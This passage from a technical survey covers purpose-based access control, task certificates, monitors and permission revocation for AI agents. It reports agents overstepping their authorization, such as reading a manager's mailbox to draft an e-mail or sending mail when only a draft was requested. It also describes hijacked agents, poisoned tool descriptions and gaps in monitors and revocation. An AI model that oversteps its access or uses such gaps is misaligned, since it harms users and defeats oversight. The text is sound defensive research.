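General purpose
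├─ Admin
│  ├─ Profiling
│  └─ Analysis
├─ Purchase
├─ Shipping
└─ Marketing
   ├─ Direct
   │  ├─ By e-mail
   │  │  ├─ Special offers
   │  │  └─ Service updates
   │  └─ By phone
   └─ Third-party
```

Each piece of data has a label with a set A of allowed purposes and a set P of prohibited ones, and each request states one purpose. Write X↓ for the purposes in X and everything below them, and X↑ for the purposes in X and everything above them. In the journal version, Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, define the permitted purposes as

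permitted = A↓ − (P↓ ∪ P↑)

Suppose a customer's record allows Admin and Direct but prohibits direct marketing by e-mail:

1. A↓ contains Admin, Profiling, Analysis, Direct and everything below Direct.
2. P↓ contains e-mail marketing, Special offers and Service updates. P↑ adds Direct, Marketing and General purpose.
3. That leaves Admin, Profiling, Analysis and marketing by phone.

An employee who asks for the record in order to phone the customer gets it, and one who wants to send a special offer does not. A request that states only "Direct" also fails, even though the label lists Direct as allowed, because direct marketing could include e-mail. (The journal article's own answer to this example leaves out marketing by phone, but its formula permits it.)

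The database refuses access for any purpose that is not explicitly allowed, so prohibitions are never strictly necessary. Byun and Li keep them because they are compact and because no allowed purpose can override them. A company might, for example, prohibit all marketing use of data about children under 13. Labels can apply to a whole table, a column, a row or a single entry, and the database rewrites each query so that it returns only data whose label permits the stated purpose.

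The system checks an employee's role to decide whether they may claim a purpose. A role can be too coarse for this, so Byun and colleagues add conditions. For example, members of the e-mail marketing team may claim "Service updates" only if their staff record assigns them to that job, and perhaps only during business hours. In *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles*, Kabir, Wang and Bertino (2011) add to the labels a third kind of purpose, which is allowed only under stated conditions.

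The role check establishes that an employee may work on service updates, but not that a given query is for a service update. Someone with the right role can state a permitted purpose and then use the addresses for something else.

### What it means to act for a purpose

Michael Tschantz, Anupam Datta and Jeannette Wing proposed a test in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012). In their account, an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose. They model the situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the likely results of each action, and a reward for achieving the purpose. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected reward that anyone can still achieve after taking action a in state s. In simplified form, an action fits the purpose if

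Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b) for every alternative b, and Q(s, a) > Q(s, stop)

The second condition excludes actions that contribute nothing to the purpose. In the office assistant's refund example, looking up last week's transactions meets the condition because the refund requires the account number. Reading the customer's old complaints does not meet it, because that doesn't make a correct refund more likely.

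An auditor can compare a log of someone's actions with the behaviour that this model predicts. If no good plan for a refund includes the logged steps, they were not for a refund. But if the steps do fit, the auditor learns much less, because they may fit a forbidden purpose equally well. The method also needs an accurate model of the office. It assumes that people plan well, so a language model that handles a legitimate refund inefficiently would appear to be acting for another purpose.

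Milan Petković, Davide Prandi and Nicola Zannone use a more concrete standard in *Purpose Control* (2011). They treat a purpose as one of the organization's business processes, represented by a diagram of its steps and the orders in which they may occur. Every access to data belongs to a case, such as one patient's treatment, and an algorithm checks step by step whether the case's log follows the diagram. In their hospital example, a doctor looking for candidates for a clinical trial opens patients' records and gives "treatment" as the reason. The algorithm detects the mismatch because the treatment process does not begin with the step the doctor logged.

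This works well for a procedure that an organization repeats and has written down. The office could describe a refund as a customer's request, a lookup and one payment, then flag any case with other steps. If an assistant's users may ask for anything, most requests would have no diagram to compare with.

### Purpose limitation in law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes purpose a legal limit on the use of personal data. Under Article 5(1)(b), organizations must collect such data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. A new purpose is therefore not automatically forbidden. Unless the person consents or a suitable law provides for the new use, Article 6(4) requires the organization to assess compatibility, taking account of at least five factors. Suppose the office collected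 customers' account numbers to pay refunds and is considering two further uses:

| Factor | Checking for duplicate refunds | Selling the list to a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close | None |
| Context in which the data was collected | Customers would probably expect it | Customers would not expect it |
| Nature of the data | Financial | Financial |
| Possible consequences for the person | A wrongly delayed refund | Unwanted offers, loss of control over the data |
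| Safeguards, such as encryption | The data stays in the office | The office can no longer apply its own |

The first use looks compatible and the second does not, but the regulation gives no weights or formula for deciding. It also treats research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place. A purpose tree can't reproduce the compatibility assessment, since a compatible purpose may be on a different branch from the original one. It can only store the result once somebody has made the assessment.

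Article 5(1)(c) adds data minimisation, which limits the data to what is necessary for the purpose. An agent can break this rule while working on exactly the task it was given.

### Agents that take more than the task needs

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, study agents that exceed their authorization without any attacker. In one example, a user asks for a draft of a follow-up e-mail. The agent already has the contact record it needs, but it also queries private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Cao and colleagues describe a task's boundary as B = (D, T, S, H), for data, tools, scope and time, so an agent can drift in four ways:

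| Kind of drift | What the agent exceeds | An office example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The information the task permits | Reading a manager's mailbox to draft a customer's e-mail |
| Tool | The tools the task permits | Using an administrator's tool for an ordinary lookup |
| Scope | The objective the user set | Sending an e-mail after a request for a draft |
| Time | The period the task was meant to last | Continuing to watch the inbox after finishing the draft |

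The benchmark has 648 tasks, each of which can be completed within the boundary but includes a tempting way to cross it. The temptation is a remark in the results of permitted calls that makes further investigation seem useful. Unlike a prompt injection, the remark contains no instructions for the agent.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tasks, and two other models attempted each one four times. A task passed automatically only if at least one of the eight attempts included all the required calls and at least two drifted. Because the tasks were selected this way, the results show how agents respond to temptation but don't measure how often they drift in ordinary work.

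The team tested 13 models, five of which appear here:

| Model | Runs that completed the task | Runs with drift | Runs that completed it without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks also drifted the most. Llama-4-Maverick rarely drifted, but it also completed few tasks. Drift was usually avoidable, since for 86% of the tasks, at least one model finished without drifting at least once. It was also persistent, as the three models with the highest drift rates drifted in about 83–86% of their attempts at tasks where they drifted at all.

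Collecting too much data was the most common kind of drift for every model, and tended to happen early in a run. Scope and time drift came later, so a limit on early searches would miss much of it. Changing the harness didn't help much. With a planner-executor harness, which plans the task before carrying it out, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift rate fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of its drift-free runs that completed the task also fell, from 94% to 23%.

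The exact rates warrant caution. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which drifted most, was one of the two models used to select the tasks, so some tasks were included because it drifted on them. In a human audit of 20 tasks, only 70% had a fully workable path within the boundary. The boundary also rests partly on unwritten professional norms, and some users would welcome an assistant that checked the customer's history first. Cao and colleagues also had a model link each kind of overreach to legal provisions. It chose the GDPR's data-minimisation rule most often, but they stress that such a link does not establish a violation.

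### Turning a request into a certificate

By design, every agent in that benchmark had tools that its task didn't require. Like Conseca and Sapien, the system that Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, describe derives limits from the user's request. It records them in a certificate, which is a short-lived entry on the server with fixed fields. One of their examples covers a request to summarize recent records:

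| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | A hash, or digital fingerprint, of the user's message |
| Holder | The user, application and session |
| Allowed actions | Read, summarize |
| Denied actions | Create, update, delete, export, administer |
| Resources | Records from 10 to 17 June 2026 |
| Confidence in this reading | 0.86 |
| Lifetime | Five minutes |

Only the user's own authenticated message can authorize a certificate, so attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's memory cannot add permissions. The server first uses the certificate to remove tools that the request doesn't justify from the list the model reads. If the user asks for a summary, for example, the list omits the export tool. The server then checks each call's arguments and expected effects against the certificate. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, a call that enters 2,350 should fail.

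In outline, the second check is

allow(call) = standing policy allows the call ∧ certificate is valid ∧ call fits the certificate

A certificate can therefore narrow the standing policy but never widen it, because the first condition applies even if a hijacked model wrote the certificate. But the certificate may not match the request. If the model leaves out the amount, any amount the standing policy allows will pass. To prove that an executed call stays within the request, Zhu and Wang have to assume that the certificate is no broader than the request and that the server never underestimates a call's effects.

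Some requests need several certificates. The request "Find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve" starts with a certificate for reading. The server issues one for deletion only after the user has chosen a record, so the agent never has permission to search and delete at the same time.

When a call passes, the server may run it, ask for confirmation or save it as a draft for a person to review, depending on the risk and on the system's confidence in its interpretation of the request. The server should not save a call that doesn't fit the certificate, even as a draft, because the draft could mislead the reviewer.

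Zhu and Wang tested the system with three open-weight models that wrote both the certificates and the tool calls. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, no unsafe action was completed, but the server accepted 40 unsafe drafts. In 24 of these, the agent went beyond the amount or resource in the request. In the other 16, a poisoned tool description disguised a deletion as the creation of a record. In a separate test, the models were fairly good at naming the kind of action a user wanted (73–85% correct) but poor at stating exactly which resources it covered (18–58%).

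The agents completed none of the 108 harmless trials outright. They produced a draft for review in 36 and failed in most of the others because the model's call was malformed. Zhu and Wang then applied stricter checks to the recorded runs. These would have eliminated the unsafe drafts but also cut the harmless ones from 36 to 15. They wrote the checks after looking at the failures, so the checks might miss new ones.

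The certificates may have done little to prevent unsafe actions from being completed. The underlying system already turned risky changes into drafts, and in a test of 176 scripted cases it completed no unsafe action with or without certificates. The study did not test live models without certificates for comparison. In the scripted test, however, certificates written by hand hid 76% of the tools on average and blocked every proposal that went beyond the request. This suggests that enforcement works when the certificate is correct, but current models often produce incorrect ones.

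### Carrying a purpose from agent to agent

A certificate on one server doesn't help when the agent hands part of the work to an agent elsewhere. Barney, Pioli and Watson (2026), in *Contextual Agent Authorization Mesh (CAAM)*, propose a signed token called a Session Context Object that accompanies the task. Their example includes these fields:

```
"purpose": "Q4 revenue audit",
"scope_ceiling": ["finance:read", "crm:read"],
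"max_hops": 3
```

No agent in the chain may alter the purpose. The ceiling lists the most any of them can do, and `max_hops` limits how many times they can delegate further. At each delegation, the delegating agent's sidecar adds a narrower sub-purpose and signs the result.

No agent holds the user's long-lived credential. When an agent proposes a tool call, the receiving sidecar checks every signature in the chain, the ceiling, the remaining hops and a risk score. It also checks the sub-purpose against the permitted boundaries, using fixed rules such as Cedar's. If every check passes, the agent gets a token that works for that one call and expires in under a minute.

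If a sub-agent in the revenue audit asks to read customer records for a sales forecast, only the purpose check can stop it, because the scope `crm:read` is within the ceiling. That check works only if someone has decided which labels belong to a "Q4 revenue audit", since the purpose itself is a phrase for people to read. The signatures prove who wrote the phrase and that nobody has changed it since, but they cannot prove that reading a particular record serves the audit.

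CAAM is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's copy of CAAM, dated 24 February 2026, lists Barney and two other independent authors but no working group. It gives no test results and expires on 28 August 2026.

The purpose can also determine the scopes, as it does in CAPMAS. Zhou and Zhang describe similar work by El Helou and colleagues, who issue tokens with the scopes that best match the task's meaning. For "refund last week's customer", a good match would include reading transactions and making payments but not exporting the customer list. This avoids writing a template for every task. However, the matching may depend on a model, and scopes with similar meanings can have very different consequences, such as reading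 one transaction and reading all of them. The task description also has to come from the user, since an injected instruction could alter one that the agent wrote.

### Checking behaviour against the agent's job

A request can be clear and still be wrong for the agent that receives it. For example, analysing a malicious prompt is normal for a security agent but strange for a travel agent. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, therefore starts from the job the organization deployed the agent to do. A model reads the organization's policies, the agent's role description and the developer's settings, and condenses them into an Intent Profile. If these sources conflict, the organization's policies take precedence over the role, and the role over the developer's settings.

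The profile covers the agent's mission, the tasks it may perform, the conditions for using each tool, the permitted data and the prohibited behaviour. It grants no permissions. The user's request is among the things checked against the profile, whereas Zhu and Wang's system derives the limits from the request.

To test the profiles, Copty and colleagues ran an unprotected GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo and collected 10,536 usable runs, 10,439 of them under attack. The attacks succeeded in 2,480 runs. Four monitors then scored each finished run from 0 to 1 for how malicious it seemed.

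The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple interpretation. Pick one successful attack and one other run at random, and AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives the attack the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The other two columns use a fixed cut-off, where any score above 0.5 raises an alarm:

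| What the monitor reads besides the run | AUROC | Alarms that were right | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| The agent's raw settings | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| No added context; it treats the user's request as the goal (AlignmentCheck) | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| An Intent Profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% |

AlignmentCheck is an existing open-source monitor that looks for actions serving a goal other than the user's. Profiles ranked the runs better than AlignmentCheck overall, but at the fixed cut-off about 24 in 100 of their alarms were false, compared with 4 in 100 for AlignmentCheck. A different cut-off might reduce the false alarms, since the monitors use their scales differently, but an organization would have to find it using its own data. The study had only 97 runs without an attack, so it provides little evidence about false alarms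 in normal work.

Part of the improvement may also have come from general security advice in the profiles rather than from purpose. The profiles included an instruction not to trust tool output and specified where a call's arguments should come from, both of which can help the monitor spot AgentDojo's attacks whatever the agent's job is.

A second test, on 887 synthetic requests to 35 agents, addresses purpose more directly. A model had to classify each request as legitimate, innocently out of scope, deliberate misuse of the agent or an attack. With the raw policies and settings, it almost never recognized requests that were innocently out of scope, scoring 8% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. With a profile made from the same documents, it scored 76%. A model wrote the requests and policies, and real policy documents are likely to be longer and less consistent.

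### Preventing a mismatch and detecting one

Certificates and purpose-bound tokens block a call before it runs. The monitors in the AgentDojo test checked runs only after they had ended, so all 2,480 successful attacks had taken effect before the monitors could flag them. The auditing methods of Tschantz and colleagues and of Petković and colleagues also work from logs.

A check made after an agent acts has more evidence of the agent's purpose. An agent might open a customer's record to process a refund or to prepare a sales pitch, and often only its next few steps show which. A monitor that waits for those steps can tell the difference, and the organization can then correct a rule or discipline an employee. Checking afterward is enough for actions the organization can undo. But it may be unable to recover a stolen payment, and it can't make a medical history private again after disclosing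 it, so those actions need a check beforehand, even one that sometimes refuses legitimate requests.

Profiles can also help before the agent acts. In a simulation, Copty and colleagues used them to rewrite or block incoming text that conflicted with the agent's job. The average rate of correct outcomes across the four kinds of request was 69% without protection, 78% with an existing filter called DataFilter, and 85% with profiles. Most of the gain over DataFilter was on out-of-scope requests. On outright attacks the two did equally well, at 66%, and legitimate requests succeeded less often than without protection (91% instead of 97%).

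### Hard cases

An employee with both shipping and marketing duties can state "Shipping" as the purpose to get an address and then use it for an advertisement. The role check in Byun and colleagues' system will allow the request, though replaying the log may later reveal the misuse if no parcel was sent. With an agent, taking the purpose from the user's message prevents injected text from setting it, but the user can still lie.

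The office might read a customer's record for two purposes, to analyse sales and to prepare a phone call. The customer's label in the earlier example permits each purpose separately, but a request can state only one. The lowest point in the tree that covers both is General purpose, which the prohibition on e-mail excludes, so the employee has to make two requests or leave one purpose unstated. A planning model doesn't resolve this either, because if the sales analysis alone justifies reading the record, the log looks the same whether or not the employee also had the call in mind. A sensible rule would require every purpose to be permitted, but software can apply it only to declared purposes.

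A stated purpose can be too broad to exclude anything. In Byun and colleagues' system, data labelled "General purpose" with no prohibitions is open to every request. Certificates can fail in the same way. In 24 of the 40 cases where Zhu and Wang's server accepted an unsafe draft, the certificate contained no limits on resources or effects. As with Sapien, a request such as "handle my inbox" gives the system little basis for excluding anything. An organization could at least have software reject certificates with empty limits and ask the user to be more specific. The user would then have to answer an extra question, and the answer might be just as vague.

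Suppose the assistant reads a customer's address to arrange a delivery, saves it in its memory, and uses it a month later to write a promotion. The certificate for the delivery expired long before, but reading the address from memory may not involve a tool call that anything checks. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a certificate doesn't show that later uses of the data are proper, and Byun and Li's model doesn't cover information flow.

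Purpose labels would therefore have to stay with the data, as readers' labels do in information-flow control. If the saved address still carried the label "Shipping", the promotion would count as a new request for a different purpose and fail. The memory would have to store the label with the address, and the harness would have to check the label whenever the agent retrieved the address. A summary of fifty customers' records would also need a label, permitting only the purposes that all fifty records allow.

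## How fast a permission can be revoked

Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires. Suppose the office discovers that an injected e-mail has hijacked its assistant, and cancels the assistant's permission to pay. The bank may keep accepting payments, because the assistant still presents a valid token and nobody has told the bank about the cancellation. How many payments get through depends on how the bank finds out.

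### Five methods

The computer scientist David Redell described the oldest of these methods in 1974. It puts an intermediary, now usually called a caretaker, between the agent and the resource. The office gives the assistant a function that forwards payments to the bank and keeps a second function that switches the first one off:

```
def make_caretaker(send_money):
    enabled = True
    def pay(recipient, amount):
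        if not enabled:
            raise PermissionError("revoked")
        return send_money(recipient, amount)
    def revoke():
        nonlocal enabled
        enabled = False
    return pay, revoke
```

The assistant receives only `pay`. Once the office calls `revoke`, the assistant's payments fail, but the office can still access the bank. Miller and colleagues used this pattern in 2003 to rebut the common belief that capabilities can't be revoked. A gateway that holds the credentials for an agent's tools can act as a caretaker for all of them. The method fails if the agent finds a way around the intermediary. For example, if the bank responds to a payment with a link that opens the account directly, the assistant can keep using that link after revocation.

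Letting a permission expire requires no message to the bank. The token contains an end time, which the bank checks against its own clock. The office revokes the permission by not issuing another token, but it cannot end the current one early.

The bank can also ask the issuer about the token each time the assistant uses it. OAuth calls this introspection, and the issuer replies that the token is active or inactive. OAuth has a separate standard for revocation, in which an application asks the issuer to cancel a token. That request goes only to the issuer, so a service that checks just the signature and the end time will still accept the token. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, call revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" when the receiver validates everything offline. They consider the delay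 of an online check acceptable in most cases. In their travel-planning example, revocation is a routine step. Agents first receive tokens for holding seats and rooms. Once the user approves the plan, the coordinating agent revokes these and issues tokens for paying.

With push, the issuer sends a revocation notice to every service that might accept the token. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standardizes such notices. A service subscribes to a stream of signed security events, including one for the end of a session, and acknowledges each event so that the issuer can resend any that went missing. Push works only at services that support it. *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Exchange, SharePoint and Teams support Microsoft's system for re-evaluating access during a session, but other Microsoft 365 services don't. *How CAE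 Works for Entra ID Service Principals* (Redmond, 2026) describes how the system can also cut off applications that become risky.

Finally, a credential can expire after a fixed number of uses. After 50 uses, for example, the agent has to ask the issuer for a new one, and the issuer refuses if it has revoked the permission. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) analyses this method and credits the OpenID Foundation with proposing it independently. The paper's simulated agents keep their own count, but a hijacked agent has no reason to count honestly, so in practice the service or a gateway should keep the count. Services also have to share a single count, because if three each keep their own, a 50-use credential allows 150 uses.

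| Method | Who must be online | If a message goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Caretaker | The intermediary, at every use | Without the order to revoke, it keeps forwarding |
| Expiry | The issuer, at each renewal | Without a renewal, an honest agent has to stop |
| Asking the issuer | The issuer, at every use | The service has no answer and must refuse or allow |
| Push | Every service, when the notice goes out | That service accepts the token until another notice arrives or the token expires |
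| Counted uses | The counter at every use, the issuer at each renewal | Without a renewal, an honest agent has to stop |

Agents can combine any of these with attenuated tokens, whose restrictions limit what each remaining action can do.

### Bounds on actions after revocation

Suppose an agent performs v actions per unit of time. Its token was issued at time t₀ with a lifetime of T, and the office revokes the permission at time r. With expiry alone, the token keeps working until t₀ + T, so

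actions after revocation ≤ v × (t₀ + T − r) ≤ v × T

The worst case is a revocation immediately after the token is issued. If the revocation is equally likely to come at any point in the token's lifetime, the average is half of v × T.

With push, the agent can act only until the notice arrives. If that takes a time d, the bound is

actions after revocation ≤ v × d

If the notice never arrives, the bound for expiry applies instead.

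For a credential with n uses, suppose the agent had already used k of them when the office revoked the permission. Then

actions after revocation ≤ n − k ≤ n

Speed doesn't appear in this bound, because a faster agent only reaches the renewal sooner.

If the service asks the issuer before every action, the only actions that can get through after a revocation are those the issuer approved just before it. Many services prefer to reuse answers to save time. If an answer remains valid for a time c, an agent that takes v actions per unit of time can take up to about v × c actions after the revocation, plus any that occur while a message is in transit.

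Parakhin, who works for the identity-software company Okta, argues that designers of access systems have neglected the request rate, v, because people are slow. A person making one request a second can make 60 before a 60-second token expires. A program making 100 a second can make 6,000, and one making 10,000 a second can make 600,000. A language model that writes each tool call separately is much slower than these programs, but a script it writes and runs can be very fast.

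### A simulated comparison

Parakhin tested these bounds in a simulation that divides time into ticks. In one scenario, an agent that updates customer records performs 100 actions per tick, and the issuer revokes its permission at the very start:

| Method | Calculation | Actions after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| A check every 23 ticks | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
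| Push with a delay of 5 ticks | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| A credential with 50 uses | 50 | 50 |

All ten runs of each method gave the same result, because the agent's speed never varied. The simulation therefore confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about real agents, networks or services. The second row is also a poor guide to introspection. Parakhin calls the method "check-on-use", but the agent performs 2,400 actions between checks. The paper's formula for this row uses a network delay of one tick instead of the five used for push. With five, the formula would predict 2,800 actions.

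The limit of 50 applies to each credential, so an agent with ten credentials could perform 500 actions after losing its permissions. Lowering the limit from 50 uses to ten raises the share of actions that require a renewal from 2% to 10%. Below about five uses, Parakhin expects the overhead to approach that of push.

Limiting the number of uses does not help much with slow agents, because it gives a tighter bound than expiry only if the use limit n is less than v × T, the call rate times the token lifetime. An assistant that makes one call every five seconds can make only 12 calls with a 60-second token, but up to 50 with a 50-use credential that never expires. In the simulation's banking scenario, where each agent acted on about half the ticks, an average of 32.3 actions got through with counted credentials, 29.9 with expiry and 14.9 with push. Expiry did well there partly because only 20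 ticks of the 120-tick lifetime remained at revocation.

A credential can have both limits, which gives

actions after revocation ≤ min(n, v × T)

This holds even if every revocation notice is lost, and any notice that arrives can only lower the number. Parakhin recommends that agents performing more than about ten actions a second not hold time-limited credentials. The formula suggests a more modest rule, that such agents not hold credentials limited only by time.

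In a third scenario, an agent increases its rate to 12 actions per tick, its trust score falls, and the system automatically revokes its permissions. After that, an average of 10.8 actions got through with a check every ten ticks, 16.0 with counted credentials, 108 with push and 2,950.8 with expiry. The tokens were valid for 3,000 ticks and the simulation lasted only 300, so none could expire before it ended, although Parakhin presents the last figure as a 184-fold advantage for counting. The comparison between periodic checks and push is more informative. Periodic checks did better because push notices took ten ticks to arrive, and the agent's next check usually came sooner.

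These bounds limit the number of actions, but not the harm each one does. If each payment can be up to $200, fifty more payments could cost the office $10,000. Parakhin acknowledges that a hijacked agent could choose its remaining actions to do the most damage. A shared budget would limit the loss, and the office could set n much lower for payments than for reading. Parakhin also notes that revocation does not remove what the agent has already read.

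### Tightening access during a task

Cancelling a permission outright may stop useful work when the evidence against an agent is weak. In October 2026 Microsoft announced controls that can instead narrow an agent's access in stages, which Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, introduces. They have three main parts:

- Dynamic Permissions gives an agent access for one task and for as long as the task takes. The agent can't receive authority that the employee sponsoring it lacks.
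- Dynamic Agent Risk continually assesses the agent, using signals from its identity, the data it handles, the device, the network and its behaviour.
- Dynamic Conditional Access changes what the agent may do as that assessment changes.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026), an agent that has read untrusted material or gone beyond its assignment could lose permission to change company data but keep permission to read it. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) lists other responses. The system can restrict the agent to less data and fewer network connections, end temporary access early, or require a person to approve important actions. At the highest levels of risk, a company can isolate or stop the agent.

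Suppose an office assistant reads an e-mail with a planted payment instruction and then tries to pay an unknown account. If permissions can be revoked one at a time, the assistant could lose `send_money` and still finish summarizing the inbox. If the alarm was false, the office has lost little. But an agent with only read access can still leak data if it is allowed to open any web address, because it can put the data in the address.

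Automatic tightening also adds a delay that the earlier bounds leave out. They start counting when somebody decides to revoke, whereas a hijacked agent starts doing harm before the risk score rises. If detection takes a time m and push then takes d, the total is

harmful actions ≤ v × (m + d)

Counted credentials don't limit the time before detection, because the issuer will renew a hijacked agent's credential whenever it runs out until the system detects the problem. When an agent needs only a second to send a stolen file, the check before the call matters more than how fast its permission can be revoked.

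The controls are new. Digital Matters cites a GeekWire report that they were in private preview in October, with wider availability planned for Microsoft's Ignite conference in November. On the first day of that conference, *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) described a preview page in Microsoft's administration portal where administrators can switch on a setting that finds and removes excessive permissions across a catalogue of resources. In Bradley's first tests, many types of resource were unsupported, and some applications showed only "Unable to check". The page alone didn't show the whole process, from a change in risk to a change in access. Also on the conference's first day, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends temporary, just-in-time access to AI agents.

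### Whether users can take a permission back

Fast revocation only helps users who can find a way to request it. Of the 21 research papers and systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions after granting them. The six include Progent, IsolateGPT and MiniScope, but the last two allow changes only between sessions, so a user who becomes suspicious during a session has to end it first.

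Two other systems, CSAgent and AirGapAgent, update their policies when the user allows or denies an action. The user cannot prevent or undo these updates, so a hasty approval can become a lasting permission.

Most of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried let users edit the agent's permissions over time. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, was an exception. Once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw that access within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened. As far as they could tell, a user could end the access permanently only by using the operating system's own controls, if it had any, or by uninstalling the app.

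At the other extreme, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Each approval was in effect a single-use credential, so nothing was left to revoke. The drawback is the number of requests. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, so users had nothing to revoke there either.

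These five products change quickly, and the researchers could observe them only from outside. But the problem does not seem limited to them. Michael and Roesner cite a separate survey of 18 commercial web agents by Zhang and Wang, which found that some options for revoking access were missing or deceptive.

### When the issuer cannot be reached

If the bank asks the issuer about a token and gets no answer, it can refuse the payment or allow it. Refusing also blocks agents that haven't been hijacked, so an attacker can stop every agent in the office by flooding the issuer with traffic. If the bank allows the payment, revocation doesn't work until the outage ends, and someone who has hijacked an assistant can use the same flood to keep its cancelled permission alive.

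For payments, refusing is usually better, because a refund that arrives an hour late does less harm than a theft of money the office can't recover. Allowing calls can be better where stopping is dangerous, as with an agent that adjusts the cooling in a vaccine store. Even then, the service could allow only the calls that keep the store cold and refuse the rest.

There are also intermediate options. A service can rely on the issuer's last answer for a limited time g, which allows at most about v × g actions after revocation. With counted credentials, the agent can keep acting during an outage until its remaining uses run out. The bound of n is therefore the same whether or not the issuer is reachable, which is an advantage over a service that allows everything. Parakhin makes this argument but did not simulate an outage.

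With push, a service that receives no notices can't tell whether nothing has happened or the connection has failed. The Shared Signals Framework lets a service request a test event, and if none arrives, the service can start asking the issuer directly or refuse risky actions. The issuer has a similar problem when a recipient doesn't acknowledge a notice. In Parakhin's version of push, the issuer waits for every acknowledgement, so one offline recipient can hold up the process or leave the old permission in force. Silverlock's Trust Ratchet avoids this by withholding sensitive data until every enforcement point has confirmed the new limits. After an outage, the issuer also has to resend the revocations it couldn't deliver, so it needs to keep them in a log that survives the outage.

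The right choice can differ between one agent's tools. The office could let its assistant read mail using a permission check up to five minutes old but require a new check for every payment. Parakhin also proposes different methods for different jobs, with push for financial operations. But for the office's payments, checking each time seems better, because the bank has to be online anyway and one more check adds little time. The office should write its chosen rule into the policy explicitly, because the default may be wrong. In Microsoft's Agent OS, for instance, when an outside policy engine reports an error, the decision can fall to a default of "allow".

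## Revoking authority that has been passed on

Suppose the office assistant has passed part of its permission to pay to the bookkeeping agent, which has passed part of that to an invoice agent. If the office assistant withdraws its grant, some of the agents further down may keep their authority because they also have it from another source. They may also have started work that will continue without them.

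### Who loses authority

A delegation graph shows who granted authority to whom, with parties as nodes and grants as arrows. In this one, the bookkeeping agent also works for a sales assistant:

```
office --> office assistant --> bookkeeping agent --> invoice agent
office --> sales assistant  --> bookkeeping agent
```

The office is the root, where all authority starts. An agent has authority if a chain of valid grants connects it to a root. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, use this idea to define what a withdrawal should do. Write G for the graph, e for the withdrawn grant and reach(G) for everyone whom such a chain connects to a root. The agents that should lose their authority are

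reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

When a delegation e is withdrawn, an agent loses all its authority exactly when every chain from a root to that agent uses e. A program can find these agents by searching the graph twice, once with e and once without.

If the office assistant withdraws its grant to the bookkeeping agent, the route through the sales assistant remains, so both searches find all four agents and no agent loses authority. A system that cancelled the whole branch below the grant would stop the bookkeeping and invoice agents, and so interrupt the sales assistant's work.

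Cancelling a whole branch is correct when everything in it descends from a single grant. Dantuluri and Sundi's gateway, for example, invalidates a token together with the tokens derived from it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) also requires revocation to reach descendants, so that cancelling a coordinating agent doesn't leave its workers running. But it is a mistake to cancel a shared agent when only one of its grants has been revoked.

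A cascade can also stop too early. Suppose the bookkeeping agent works only for the office assistant, and the invoice agent belongs to an outside accounting firm. Withdrawing the assistant's grant should cut off both agents. If the office's system follows grants only within its own records, it cancels the bookkeeping agent but misses the invoice agent. Liu and colleagues point out that OAuth revocation has this limit because it happens at the server that issued the token.

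In VERA, organizations sign every grant and every withdrawal. Each agent's organization also signs a complete list of the grants the agent has accepted, so nobody can make an agent with valid authority look revoked by leaving out one of its grants. The accounting firm can then check the result without asking a central server. The check took under half a second for a graph of 2,000 agents. VERA doesn't deliver the withdrawal notices, so the delays that affect any revocation still apply.

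A system must calculate the effects of simultaneous withdrawals together. Suppose the office assistant and the sales assistant in the original graph both withdraw their grants to the bookkeeping agent. Either withdrawal alone would cut no one off, because the other grant would remain. A system that calculated the two results separately and merged them would therefore leave both the bookkeeping agent and the invoice agent active. It has to remove both grants first and then search the graph. An organization that cancels many grants during a security incident could easily run into this problem. In random graphs, merging separate results missed at least one agent in an average of 21% of the cases that Liu and colleagues sampled.

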